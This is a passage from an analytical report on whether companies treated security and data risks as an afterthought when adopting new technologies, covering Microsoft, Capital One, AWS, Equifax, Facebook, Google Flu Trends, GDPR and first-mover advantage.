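When the FBI published its warning, Microsoft replied in *Don't be a Victim!* that only its customers could install the patches. This was true, but the flaws were in software that Microsoft had sold them. Microsoft had competed for years by adding features, as Bill Gates, then its chairman, acknowledged in a memo to all staff in January 2002 (Microsoft, 2002). He wrote that in future, when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security".

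Security experts had criticised Windows and Microsoft's email program, Outlook, for years, according to CRN's *Gates Calls For New Focus On Security* (2002). A company spokesman said at the time that the memo was not a response to any particular attack, but ten years later, in *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* (2012), Microsoft attributed it to a series of attacks that included the Code Red and Nimda worms. The company had announced two security programmes in 2001 but, according to eWeek's *Gates*, it had always gone back to concentrating on usability.

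This time Microsoft stopped development while more than 8,500 engineers searched millions of lines of Windows code for security flaws. The company expected the review to last 30 days, but it took nearly twice as long and cost more than $100 million, according to Gates's account in CRN's *Gates Issues Security Progress Report* (2002). Fisher (2002), in *Microsoft Shelled Out Millions on Security*, noted that the company had just reported a quarterly profit of more than $1.5 billion. The halt therefore cost roughly 7% of one quarter's profit.

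The review was retrofitting on a huge scale, since engineers were looking for old mistakes in code that was nearly ready or already in use. In July 2004 Microsoft launched the Security Development Lifecycle, which spread this work over the whole life of a product. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, explain how it worked:

- A security adviser joined the product team when it began planning.
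- During design, the team built a threat model. For each component it worked out what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it, how likely harm was and what would prevent it. The team also switched off features that few customers needed.
- While writing the program, engineers ran tools that scanned the code for common errors, and fed the program malformed data to see if it broke.
- Two to six months before completion, a separate security team reviewed the product. If it found a pattern of flaws, the product team was supposed to return to the stage that had let them through, as well as fixing them.

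Microsoft made the process compulsory for software that handled personal data, ran in organisations or connected to the internet. Managers whose bonuses depended on the launch date now also had to satisfy people outside their own teams. Lipner and Howard's colleagues considered the threat models the most valuable part of the process. They thought hiring people to attack the finished product was useful for judging whether it was ready, but a poor way to make it secure.

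By Microsoft's own count, Windows Server 2003, the first operating system to go through most of these steps, had 63% fewer serious vulnerabilities in its first year than Windows 2000 had in its first year. The count compares only two products and includes only flaws that somebody found. Lipner and Howard considered it too early for firm conclusions. Schneier on Security's *Results, Not Resolutions* (2002) had warned that progress on security is much harder to measure than progress on features. The process also did not prevent Microsoft's later failures in the cloud.

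Microsoft knew about the risk, sold products without adequate protection and changed course after serious attacks, so it appears to meet the test. Its best defence is that it made a deliberate choice, as it had long maintained that very tight security makes software harder to use, and its customers kept buying. If Microsoft did weigh the risk this way, it was not careless, and Anderson's reasoning suggests that it may even have made a good bet. It won the market first and paid for the repairs out of a small part of its profits, while businesses that lost data through Windows flaws bore much of the remaining cost.

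### Who paid for the delay

Microsoft paid for its own review. CD Universe's owner had to warn its customers, hire a security firm and absorb any lost sales. Card companies had told merchants that they would be responsible for fraud if they took card numbers without an encrypted server, which gave merchants a direct reason to install one.

Individual customers lost little money to card fraud because of the $50 limit. The limit also let shops make generous-sounding promises at little cost. One online retailer, eShop, promised to cover any loss from using a card on its site, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Cyberspace Experts Seek to Allay Concerns About Credit Cards*. Customers still had to check their statements and dispute false charges in time, or they could end up paying.

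Much of the remaining cost fell on outsiders. InternetNews' *Hack Results in Action by Credit Card Firms* reported that after the CD Universe theft, Discover cancelled and replaced about 10,000 cards and American Express replaced others. Neither company had any part in how the shop stored its data. Taxpayers paid for 14 FBI field offices and seven Secret Service offices to investigate the later thefts.

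The card companies could at least act, because merchants that wanted to take cards had to accept their rules. They still did not begin until 2001, so bearing part of a loss does not guarantee a quick response. People whose personal details were at risk had much less influence. They could shop elsewhere, if they noticed the problem, or hope that a regulator would step in. The $50,000 for Toysmart's customer list went to the company's creditors.

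## What happened when companies moved to the cloud?

Most companies that considered the cloud knew security was a risk, and many stayed away because of it. The failures at Capital One and Microsoft, which US officials investigated in detail, happened mainly because the companies carried out already well-known precautions badly or never finished them.

### Who secures what

A company that rents computing power shares the work of security with the provider, an arrangement providers call shared responsibility. The provider guards the buildings, maintains the machines and the network, and keeps customers' systems apart. The customer decides who can log in, what each account may do and which stored files are open to the internet. The division depends on the service. A company that rents a bare machine has to patch whatever it installs. One that rents hosted email leaves nearly all the security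 work to the provider, but must still close the account of an employee who leaves.

Customers can easily misread the division. A manager who hears that the cloud is secure may assume that the company's own set-up is secure too. Mistakes can also go unnoticed, because a storage folder left open to the public still works normally for the staff who use it.

Staff could also bypass the people who would have checked new systems. A new server once required a purchase order and a visit from the IT department, but anyone with a payment card could rent one from a cloud provider in minutes. Chuvakin (2025), in *AI Adoption*, a staff post on a Google Cloud forum, recalls how developers in the mid-2010s set up cloud systems as experiments. They didn't secure them because the experiments held no sensitive data, and some believed the cloud made them secure anyway. When their bosses asked them to move the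 company's real systems, they used the experiments as the template. Leaving the experiments unsecured had been reasonable, but nobody reconsidered that decision when the data changed. This is one insider's recollection and doesn't show how often this happened. The TechRadar article also describes misconfigured systems, as well as pressure from the industry, the media and peers to adopt quickly.

### A hundred million card applications

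Capital One, a large US bank, made moving to the cloud part of its strategy. In October 2015 its chief information officer, Rob Alexander, told an Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference that the bank could operate more securely in Amazon's cloud than in its own data centres (Fortune, 2015). The bank had eight data centres in 2014 and planned to have none by the end of 2020, according to *After the Capital One Breach, Should Big Business Fear the Public Cloud?* (Hackett, 2019). CIO Dive reported that the bank's stated policy was to use a new cloud service only once it was sure it could meet its security commitments.

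In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former AWS engineer, copied the personal details of about 100 million Americans and 6 million Canadians from Capital One's cloud storage. According to the Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. Paige A. Thompson* (2025), an appeal ruling on her sentence, she ran a script that scanned millions of AWS addresses for weaknesses. When she found a vulnerable account, she queried it for security credentials, logged in with them and downloaded any stored data they gave her access to. She also ran cryptocurrency miners on some customers' accounts, and AWS billed the customers for the computing power.

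Thompson obtained credentials from at least 200 organisations and data from at least 30. Some of the others may have avoided losing data because their credentials gave access to very little, a limit that the customer sets. Others may have had nothing she wanted.

Most of the data she took from Capital One came from credit card applications, some dating back to 2005, which included names, birthdates and incomes. Capital One said the files also held about 140,000 US Social Security numbers, 80,000 bank account numbers and a million Canadian Social Insurance numbers. In January 2021, the bank discovered about 4,700 more people whose Social Security numbers were in the files.

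The bank learned of the theft from a security professional who had received messages about it from Thompson in June 2019. It confirmed the breach on July 19, nearly four months after it happened, and the FBI arrested Thompson soon afterwards. According to the bank, the government believes it recovered the data and has found no sign that anyone used it for fraud.

### What the regulator found

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found in its *Consent Order* (2020) that in or around 2015 Capital One had "failed to establish effective risk assessment processes" before moving its systems to the cloud. The OCC also found fault with the bank's network security, its safeguards against data leaving the system and its handling of alerts. Internal auditors had missed numerous weaknesses, and the board had not held managers to account for some of the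 concerns the auditors did raise. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

The OCC (2020) also fined the bank $80 million, citing its lack of an effective process for assessing risk before it moved to the cloud and its slowness to correct the deficiencies. The OCC gave the bank credit for how it notified customers and put things right.

These findings do not mention haste, competition or the breach itself. Others made those links. CyberScoop suggested that security can get lost when developers take on more responsibility for making money, and noted that the bank had increased its technology staff from 2,500 in 2011 to 9,000. Computing's *Capital One management was alerted by staff of multiple security issues* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that many of the bank's security staff thought their team was too small to keep up with routine precautions, and had told management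 so. This fits the OCC's findings about ignored concerns, but the OCC did not find that the security team was too small, and the idea that the bank cut corners to get ahead of its rivals remains a guess.

Capital One is a borderline case under the test for an afterthought. The risk was knowable, since federal guidelines already set information security standards for banks. In *A Case Study of the Capital One Data Breach*, Neto, Madnick and colleagues ask why such requirements did not prevent the theft. But the bank had talked about cloud security from the beginning, and the OCC faulted it for an ineffective risk assessment, not for lacking one. The bank seems to have considered the right risk, controlled it poorly and then been slow to act on the problems its own auditors did find.

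The OCC's order would make a future case easier to judge. It required the bank to give examiners a full risk assessment before any major change in technology, and to track every gap in its controls and either close it or formally accept the risk. A record like that from 2015 would have let an outsider tell whether managers had overlooked a gap or knowingly accepted it. The OCC has since lifted the order, according to American Banker's *Capital One released from consent order related to 2019 data breach*.

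The fine went to the US Treasury. Customers settled their lawsuits separately for $190 million, according to *Former Seattle tech worker convicted of wire fraud and computer intrusions* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Western District of Washington). That is about $1.90 for each American affected.

### A key from 2016

Microsoft's failure was on the provider's side of the division, where customers could do very little about it. When someone signs in to hosted email, the provider's identity system issues a token, which is a digital pass, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who steals the key can make their own passes. In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese government did this with a key Microsoft created in 2016, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The group got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations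 and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

Companies usually protect against a stolen key by replacing keys often, so that old ones stop working. Microsoft had automated this for its business customers but still replaced consumer keys by hand, and infrequently. In 2021 it linked a major outage to the manual process and stopped replacing consumer keys altogether. It had meant to retire the 2016 key that March, but the work was delayed, and no alert told the responsible team that an old key was still active. In effect, Microsoft protected customers from another outage by leaving them more exposed to a stolen key, and it did not return to fix the problem.

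The stolen key should have opened only consumer accounts. But customers had asked for a single service that listed the keys for both consumer and business systems, and when Microsoft provided one, it did not adequately update the software that was supposed to tell the two kinds of key apart. The flaw let the key open essentially any account on Microsoft's hosted email service, anywhere in the world.

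The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the intrusion. Its security staff noticed unusual access to its mail systems on June 15, 2023, and an alert the department had written itself went off several times the next day. The alert relied on a log of who had opened which mailbox, and Microsoft provided that log only to customers who paid for a premium service. The Board said that providers should stop charging extra for such logs.

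The Board's comparison of Microsoft with other companies is harder to dismiss than its severe verdict on Microsoft's culture, which may owe something to hindsight. It interviewed several large cloud providers and found they had controls that Microsoft lacked. Investigators had also connected the same hackers to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than 20 other companies. The other major providers had since worked to redesign their systems against this kind of theft, so Microsoft had a warning and examples to follow. The Board accepted that any one of the mistakes might be understandable by itself, but it objected to the whole series. It also criticized Microsoft for choosing to leave an explanation of the theft on its website for months when the company knew it was wrong. When the review ended, Microsoft still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key.

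Unlike Capital One, Microsoft probably meets the test. It knew about the risk, had no working control on old consumer keys, and fixed the problem after the intrusion. The Board quoted Bill Gates's 2002 memo on choosing security over features and concluded that the company had moved away from that principle. It recommended that Microsoft consider giving new cloud features lower priority than security work until security had substantially improved.

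Microsoft's president, Brad Smith (2024), told Congress in *Microsoft's Work to Strengthen Cybersecurity Protection* that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the Board's report and was acting on all 16 recommendations that applied to it. He said that the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers were working on security, and that part of senior executives' pay would depend on progress. In *Prioritizing security above all else*, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff to "do security" when it conflicted with another priority.

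This is close to what Gates wrote 22 years earlier. The new policy on pay addresses the incentives of the people who set launch dates, at least at the top of the company. But *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that Microsoft halted work on its main products in 2002 and did not do so this time. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are nearly there and twelve have made significant progress. This is the company's own count of work done, and customers can't tell from it how much harder the next intrusion would be.

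### Was it safer to stay away?

Many early buyers were cautious. Fortune recalled that they were reluctant to put sensitive data on the same machines as their competitors' data and to trust Amazon, a bookseller, with it. Security was the reason banks most often gave for avoiding cloud services, according to *Dispatch from Vegas*, a report by the research firm Celent from the 2015 AWS conference. Those banks put managing risk ahead of moving quickly and accepted the disadvantages of waiting.

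Companies that waited also kept the risks of their own data centres. A technology executive writing on an AWS blog described constantly trading off cost, quality, security and time to market in his data centres, and admitted that a rushed installation or a carelessly reviewed firewall change could weaken security. He was sure that AWS spent more on protecting its platform than he had for supporting his entire business. Waiting also had commercial disadvantages. Capital One wanted capacity that could grow for Black Friday and shrink afterwards, and Alexander said that AWS helped the bank attract engineers, according to Constellation Research's *GE, Capital One Give AWS the Rub at re:Invent*.

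One clear security advantage of the cloud is that a provider can repair its part for every customer at once. The online shops that lost card numbers around 2000 had left free Windows patches uninstalled, sometimes for years. Within two weeks of the State Department's first call in 2023, Microsoft had cancelled the stolen key and the passes made with it, and its customers had nothing to install.

It is much harder to say whether the cloud is safer overall than a company's own data centre. Many of the people who say it is sell cloud services or have staked their careers on them. In 2015 Fortune observed that criminals were breaking into corporate data centres while the big cloud providers avoided such break-ins, but news coverage is a poor guide to how often breaches occur. If cautious companies kept their most sensitive data out of the cloud, thieves had less reason to attack it. A fair comparison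 would count breaches among similar companies with similar data, some using the cloud and some not.

Even so, the worries that Fortune described were mostly about the provider's half of the work, and Capital One lost its data through its own half. Alexander may well have been right that Amazon ran a safer data centre than the bank did. Online shoppers had made a similar mistake when they worried about card numbers being stolen in transit rather than from the shop's hard disk. On this evidence, "afterthought" fits the developers' experiments and Microsoft's old keys, but it is too strong for the cloud boom as a whole, because companies more often knew what they ought to do and did not check that they had done it.

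### When the provider fails

Customers who configure their cloud services correctly can still lose access to them when the provider's systems fail. On October 20, 2025, a fault at AWS's data centres in northern Virginia disrupted services around the world for much of the day, including Snapchat, the payment app Venmo and several British banks. Amazon found that two automated processes had interfered with each other and left a blank entry in the address system that other software used to locate one of its main databases. Engineers restored the database within about three hours, but the resulting faults in other services took much longer to fix. Customers could not have found the flaw beforehand because it was in software that only Amazon could see.

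Moving to a shared cloud provider can reduce each company's downtime but increase the risk that customers lose several services at once. Suppose 100 companies run their own data centres, and each is down for 20 hours a year, at different times. They all move to one provider that is down for only five hours a year. Each company now has 15 fewer hours of downtime, but all 100 are down at the same time. A customer whose bank card stops working may then find that a spare card from another bank has stopped too.

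A company can partly protect itself by keeping a second provider ready or by running its most important service somewhere else. This is expensive because staff have to build and test everything twice, and a set-up that few people understand leads to new mistakes. Capital One has instead closed all its data centres and, in Alexander's words on an AWS page, "gone all in on AWS".

The commercial case for a backup is also weak. An insurer may lose customers to its rivals if its phone lines fail while theirs still work. But if the rivals also use Amazon, their lines fail at the same time, so customers have nowhere better to go and will probably blame Amazon.

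## What happened when companies gathered big data?

Companies that kept huge amounts of data because storage had become cheap also built up risk, even while nothing went wrong. Of four well-known cases, Facebook's sharing of its users' data is the clearest example of a company treating risk as an afterthought, and the credit bureau Equifax is probably another. The data-processing system Hadoop and Google's flu estimates had serious faults, but they aren't examples of risk being treated as an afterthought.

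### Keep everything, decide later

A company using a conventional database has to choose what to keep, because someone must design the database around the questions it will answer. Companies that used Hadoop could save raw records first and think of questions later. Keeping a record cost almost nothing, and they couldn't recover a deleted one if it later turned out to be valuable.

Data that companies had gathered for other purposes sometimes proved useful. In 2008 Google launched a model that estimated flu levels from people's searches. It built the model on searches going back to 2003, which it had not collected to track flu.

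A company budgets for the small cost of storage, but it may never budget for the possible loss, which grows with the amount of data. Suppose our insurer saves a million customer records a year and deletes none. If thieves have a 2% chance each year of taking them all, and each stolen record causes $10 of harm, the expected harm is $200,000 in the first year and $2 million in the tenth. If the insurer deleted records after two years, the expected harm would never exceed $400,000 a year. Some of the card applications that Thompson took from Capital One were about 14 years old.

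Gathering data creates risks besides theft. A company can share old data for a purpose that the people it describes never agreed to, and analysts can misread data that was not collected to answer their question.

### A cluster without locks

Yahoo did much of the early work on Hadoop. In a presentation at Hadoop World (2009), a conference in New York, Yahoo said that Hadoop's servers "trust the users to declare who they are". This meant that anyone on the system could log in under a colleague's name.

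*Hadoop Security Design* (O'Malley, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) described a second gap. Hadoop cuts each file into blocks and spreads them over many machines. A central machine keeps a list of the files and who may read them. A program asks this machine where the blocks are, then fetches them directly from the machines that store them. Those machines did not check the file permissions, so anyone who supplied a block's ID could read it, and anyone could write new blocks.

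That was tolerable while a few colleagues analysed web pages. But Yahoo now wanted to put customer and financial data on machines shared across the company. Its engineers chose Kerberos, an established system in which a central server checks each user's identity and issues a ticket that other machines accept. A single Hadoop job could run thousands of tasks at once, and the Kerberos server might be overloaded if each task requested a ticket. So the engineers designed a pass that all the tasks in a job could share, and a separate pass for each block of data that the storage machines could verify themselves. They aimed to keep the slowdown to 3% or less.

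Adding security to Hadoop took eight developers about six months, according to a talk at the Kerberos Conference (2010), and Yahoo was running the result on its production machines by the time of the talk. That was fairly little work for a retrofit, but the first secure version did not support access over the open internet, and the old mode remained available for compatibility and for single-user machines. According to Apache Hadoop's *Hadoop in Secure Mode*, a later guide, operators must still set up authentication themselves if they want any restrictions on who can reach their data.

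Yahoo knew about the risk and had run Hadoop without a control to address it. But according to the design documents, Yahoo made the change because it had a new use for the system. The documents mention no theft or outside pressure, so on this evidence Yahoo does not meet the third condition. Unlike the developers in Chuvakin's account of the cloud, Yahoo's engineers reconsidered security when the data changed. A company that put customer records on an open Hadoop system and closed it only after a theft would meet all three conditions.

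### Equifax's expired certificates

Equifax collects people's credit histories and sells reports on them to lenders. Those people did not choose Equifax and cannot take their records elsewhere, so most of the harm from a theft falls on them rather than on Equifax. In 2017 hackers stole the company's data on 148 million people, or 56% of American adults.

The hackers got into Equifax's system through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free toolkit for building websites, about two months after a patch for the flaw came out. They were inside the system for 76 days, according to Fortune's *Equifax Hack Lasted for 76 Days, Compromised 148 Million People* (2018). Equifax had known since a 2015 audit that its patching had problems, but it largely trusted staff to install patches and never did a follow-up audit.

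The House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) summarises a 14-month investigation by the committee's Republican staff. They found that an "aggressive growth strategy and accumulation of data" had made Equifax's systems complex, and that its old custom-built software was especially hard to secure. The company had also let more than 300 security certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring critical parts of its network. Monitoring tools need valid certificates to inspect encrypted traffic. Equifax could not see the stolen data leaving because one of these certificates had been out of date for 19 months.

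Equifax could have acted on the audit and the expired certificates at the time, so the investigators had more than hindsight to support calling the breach "entirely preventable". Their findings were also not especially partisan. In *What the Next Congress Should Do to Prevent a Recurrence*, House Oversight and Science Committee Democrats (2018) said that the investigation confirmed earlier findings, but objected that the Republicans had left out the Democrats' proposed reforms.

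It is less certain that growth was to blame. A company that grows slowly can also forget to renew a certificate, and some of Equifax's problems came from old software rather than new data. Equifax probably still meets the test, because it knew about the risk, had controls that did not work and fixed them after the theft. But it mainly failed to maintain its controls as it grew, and the test fits a careless launch better than this kind of slow neglect.

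### What Facebook's users shared about their friends

In April 2010 Facebook launched a tool that let outside apps collect data about anyone who installed them and about that person's friends, without needing the friends' consent. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) lists 30 kinds of information an app could collect about a friend, including photos, birthday and work history. Friends could opt out on a settings page for apps, but people who used no apps had little reason to look there.

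The FTC accused Facebook of deceiving users about this sharing, and Facebook settled in 2012. Around that time, Facebook put a warning on its main privacy page. It removed the warning about four months after the settlement took effect, while the sharing continued.

By August 2013 Facebook had decided internally to end apps' access to friends' data. An audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. One employee was surprised that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason". That year Facebook also considered cutting off apps whose makers spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising with it. Under this plan, bigger spenders would only have had to confirm that they needed the data.

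In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year. Some notice was reasonable, because a sudden change could have broken apps that people used. But Aleksandr Kogan, a Cambridge University researcher, already had an app, so he could still collect friends' data when a new app could not. Phillips, writing for the FTC in *Opinion of the Commission*, found that this made Kogan an appealing partner for Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy.

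That summer, people were offered a few dollars to answer a survey and let Kogan's app read their Facebook profiles. Half of them refused at first, so the app displayed a false statement that it would not collect identifying information. Between 250,000 and 270,000 people took part, and the app also collected data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. Kogan used the participants' answers to learn which Facebook "likes" went with which personality traits. He could then use the friends' likes to estimate their personality traits, even though they had not taken the survey. Cambridge Analytica used the results to profile voters and target advertising.

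Facebook prohibited app makers from selling or passing on the data, but generally required them only to tick a box accepting its rules. After press reports in December 2015, it demanded that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica delete the data they held. Kogan and an affiliate of Cambridge Analytica certified that they had, but according to Phillips, others still held some of it. Facebook had no way to recall copied data, unlike a software company that can send a patch to every customer.

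Facebook plainly meets the test if the government's account is right, though the company settled the case and no court tried the allegations. It knew of the risk by 2012 at the latest, relied on a tick box and restricted access only after the FTC's first case. Some companies kept private access to friends' data until June 2018. In 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty, about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue, after a three-to-two vote. Facebook must now review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch. Such a review might have exposed the problem in 2010.

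### Why Google saw too much flu

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) tracks the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, but its figures come out a week or two late. Google built Google Flu Trends to estimate that share sooner. Its engineers compared 50 million search terms with the CDC's past figures and kept the 45 that worked best.

The engineers had only 1,152 CDC figures to match, so some search terms were bound to fit by accident. If each of 50 million unrelated terms had a one-in-a-million chance of a good match, about 50 would match. Searches about high school basketball fitted well, for example, because the season runs through the winter. The engineers removed those by hand, but the model could still track winter rather than flu.

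Google Flu Trends, a model that estimated flu levels, missed the first wave of swine flu, which arrived out of season in the spring of 2009, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. Google revised the model that September. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013, according to *Psychological AI*, and early in 2013 its estimate was more than double the CDC's.

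Alarming news may have led healthy people to search for flu that winter, but it cannot explain two years of errors. Google's changes to its search engine are a likelier cause. In 2011 Google began to suggest related searches, and by early 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could increase flu searches even if no more people had flu, and the model did not account for them.

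Simply using CDC figures that were three weeks old predicted current flu levels more accurately than Google Flu Trends did, and combining the two sources worked better still. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, nevertheless think that the model deserves a better reputation. Earlier critics had judged it against the CDC's final figures without allowing for errors in the early figures that officials had at the time. Kandula and Shaman compared Google's estimates with those early figures by mean squared error, which gives extra weight to large misses. Google's error was about 2.5 times the CDC's in most seasons, but 33 times in 2012–13. A correction based on the previous three weeks of data would have reduced Google's error by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13.

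Google does not meet the test. It knew after 2009 that the Flu Trends model could fail, but it kept comparing the estimates with the CDC's figures and revised the model three times. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by a team from Google and the CDC, evaluated how the model performed during the pandemic. These checks addressed the right risk, even if Google made poor use of them. Google also offered the estimates as a supplement to official figures, so health officials still had the CDC's counts when the model went wrong. It closed the service in 2015.

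### The projects nobody hears about

These cases are famous because something went wrong. A shop that uses old sales records to order the right number of umbrellas does not make the news. In *Twitter*, a reply to other researchers, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) stressed that many of the problems they had found in Google Flu Trends were not inherent to big data.

A project can do harm without causing a scandal, though. Facebook had more than 36 million outside apps in 2012, and few people could name any but Kogan's. Yet Facebook's senior managers observed in 2013 that app makers were widely misusing their access to friends' data. Most of the people affected probably never found out. The four cases help to explain how data projects fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

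### Europe's late control

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect in May 2018, years after the boom began. It requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than their purpose needs and to delete the data when that purpose ends. This is close to the opposite of keeping all data and deciding later how to use it. European law had included similar principles since 1995, but the penalties were new. They can reach 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, as *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe's Privacy Regulation (GDPR)* notes.

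Regulators received 144,376 complaints and 89,271 notices of data breaches in the first year of the GDPR. *Understanding and Benchmarking the Impact of GDPR on Database Systems* (2019) calls the notices the clearest sign that the law was effective. But the law requires companies to report serious breaches, so the number of notices mainly shows that companies were reporting them, not that there were fewer breaches.

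Better evidence comes from trackers, code that records what visitors do on a website. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) used websites the law didn't cover to predict how many trackers the affected sites would have had without it. By December 2019, the affected sites averaged about 6.4 fewer trackers than predicted, and the gap had widened over time.

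Websites also lost business. Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver (2024), in *Regulating Privacy Online*, studied 1,084 online companies and found that recorded page views and revenue from EU users fell by 12%. Part of the drop was real, and part came from changes in what the companies' software recorded. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage* (2024) covered 6,387 websites and found that weekly visits were down by about 5% three months after the regulation took effect and by 10% after 18 months. The smallest sites were among the hardest hit, although nearly a quarter of all sites gained. The losses grew with enforcement rather than with the deadline for compliance.

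Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, found that most studies report harm to companies, while some also find real improvements in privacy. He warns that it is hard to find companies unaffected by the law to use as a comparison. Lost website visits are also much easier to count than data thefts that never happened because a company had already deleted its records.

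## Does moving first pay?

Moving first pays in some markets, but on average pioneers don't do well. Dot-com companies that raised more money to grow quickly were no more likely to survive than the rest. A company may still gain from looking modern, whether or not the technology works. In recent surveys, a minority of companies report doing well from AI, but the surveys don't show whether these companies succeeded because they were early.

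### When an early lead lasts

A first-mover advantage is a lasting gain that comes from entering a market before rivals. Marvin Lieberman, a professor of strategy at UCLA, argues in *First Mover Advantage* (2010) that a pioneer can keep its lead only if the market has at least one of four features:

- The market has network effects, and the pioneer has the first chance to build up a crowd of users.
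- Customers face switching costs, so later entrants have to spend more to attract them.
- The pioneer can take scarce inputs, such as the best sites or raw materials. Lieberman thinks this rarely gives a large advantage in practice.
- The pioneer has technology that rivals can't copy, perhaps because it holds a patent or because its costs fall as it learns from experience. Rivals can still overtake it where technology changes quickly.

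Our insurer has little of this protection, because network effects and switching costs do little to keep its policyholders. It would learn from its own calls which questions confuse people, and rivals can't listen to those recordings. But a rival that waits a year can probably buy a better model from the same developer, and can learn how the insurer's assistant works by calling it. The insurer is also using a new tool in an existing market, whereas Lieberman's generalisations apply most directly to fundamentally new products.

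### The case for going second

Pioneers teach customers what the product is for and discover by trial and error which designs work. Followers benefit from both at lower cost. Many markets eventually settle on one design, and a company that enters at that point avoids most of the failed experiments. Lieberman notes that experts often recommend waiting until then to established companies, which have the sales staff and factories to expand quickly once demand takes off. A start-up without those resources may do better to pioneer.

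Early research seemed to show that pioneers ended up with large market shares, but it often left out the pioneers that had failed. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) used historical records to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories and found that almost half of the pioneers had failed. The companies that led these markets early on had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, and they did much better in the long run.

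Whether studies find a first-mover advantage also depends on what they measure. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* describes a 1997 analysis by VanderWerf and Mahon, who found that studies were far more likely to detect an advantage if they measured market share. When they excluded those studies and some others with questionable designs, they found no evidence of an advantage. Profit is a better test because a company can buy market share by selling at a loss. Boulding and Christen found in 2003 that being first reduced long-run profits on average across industries. Pioneers of second-generation mobile networks in Europe gained market share and profit, but lost both gains when the third generation arrived.

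Being late is no advantage in itself, though. *Late Mover Advantage* (Shankar, Carpenter and Krishnamurthi, 1998) found that late entrants with an innovative product could grow faster than the pioneer and win more repeat purchases. Those that offered nothing new won fewer repeat purchases than the pioneer, and their marketing was less effective.

### What happened to the dot-coms that grew fast

Many dot-com founders and investors believed that the first company to become large would keep the market. They called their strategy "get big fast", which meant growing at almost any cost to shut out rivals. In November 1999 Toby Lenk, who ran the online toy shop eToys, dismissed competition from Toys "R" Us and Wal-Mart by saying "We have first mover advantage", but the company later failed.

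Goldfarb, Kirsch and Miller (2006), in *Was there too little entry during the Dot Com Era?*, tested the strategy on companies that had sent business plans to a single venture capital fund, so the sample includes many that never raised money or became well known. They started with 1,142 proposals and removed those that didn't rely on the internet, those that never launched a website with something to sell, and a few with missing data. They followed the remaining 788 companies through 2004.

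The crash destroyed a huge amount of paper wealth but did not wipe out most dot-coms. Within five years of starting, 47% of the companies had closed. After 1999, an average of about 14% closed each year, close to the rate of about 15% for both carmakers in the 1900s and television makers in the early 1950s. Penicillin makers closed far less often, at about 6% a year.

Goldfarb and colleagues could not see which companies had tried to get big fast, so they used the amount of money each had raised as a stand-in. About 41% had raised private equity, meaning money from venture funds, wealthy individuals or insiders in return for part of the company. After allowing for when companies started and how they planned to earn money, they found no measurable link between the amount raised and survival. This is surprising, because investors are supposed to choose better businesses and help run them. The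 researchers infer that trying to get big fast was a bad strategy that cancelled out these benefits. They may be right, but the investors may also have been poor at choosing businesses.

Survival is a crude measure of success, because a small website that supports its owner counts as much as Amazon. A venture fund may also close a modest company that its founder would happily have kept going, which would make funded companies look worse than they were. The researchers counted 57 acquired companies as survivors, although some may have sold cheaply in desperation. The data also don't show which company entered each market first.

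Goldfarb and colleagues estimated investors' returns on the 138 companies that had each raised at least $3 million. Of these, 69 had closed, 17 had paid out an average of $72.6 million, and 52 were still operating. Investors in the first two groups lost 44.5% a year. If each of the other 52 had also paid out $72.6 million, the return on all 138 would have been 11.1% a year, which is poor for venture capital.

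Some early investors did very well. Goldfarb and colleagues cite a study by Hendershott, who calculated that $1 of venture capital invested in dot-coms between 1995 and 2000 was worth $1.80 at the end of 2001. Almost all of the gain came from a handful of companies funded between 1995 and 1997. Hendershott thought early investors had found the most profitable opportunities, and this explained the gain better than first-mover advantages in particular markets.

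### Why investors copied one another

Investors can all make the same mistake even if each reasons sensibly. In Goldfarb and colleagues' model, venture capitalists take turns deciding whether an opportunity suits a large company, a small one or none. Each has some private information, which may be wrong, and can see what earlier investors chose, but the results of those choices take time to arrive.

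Suppose the first five investors all back large companies. The sixth has information that favours a small one, but she assumes the other five had good reasons, so she backs a large company too. Later investors can't tell from her choice what she knew. The seventh reasons the same way, and the crowd keeps growing although nobody has learned anything new. In the researchers' worked example, five investments in large companies are enough to start this, partly because everyone starts out believing that large companies are more likely to succeed.

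The copying can last only until results arrive, and the dot-coms' results took a while. After Christmas 1998, commentators judged online shops by their sales and customer numbers, and few expected a profit. A year later sales had doubled or tripled, but many shops were clearly still losing money, and the crash soon followed.

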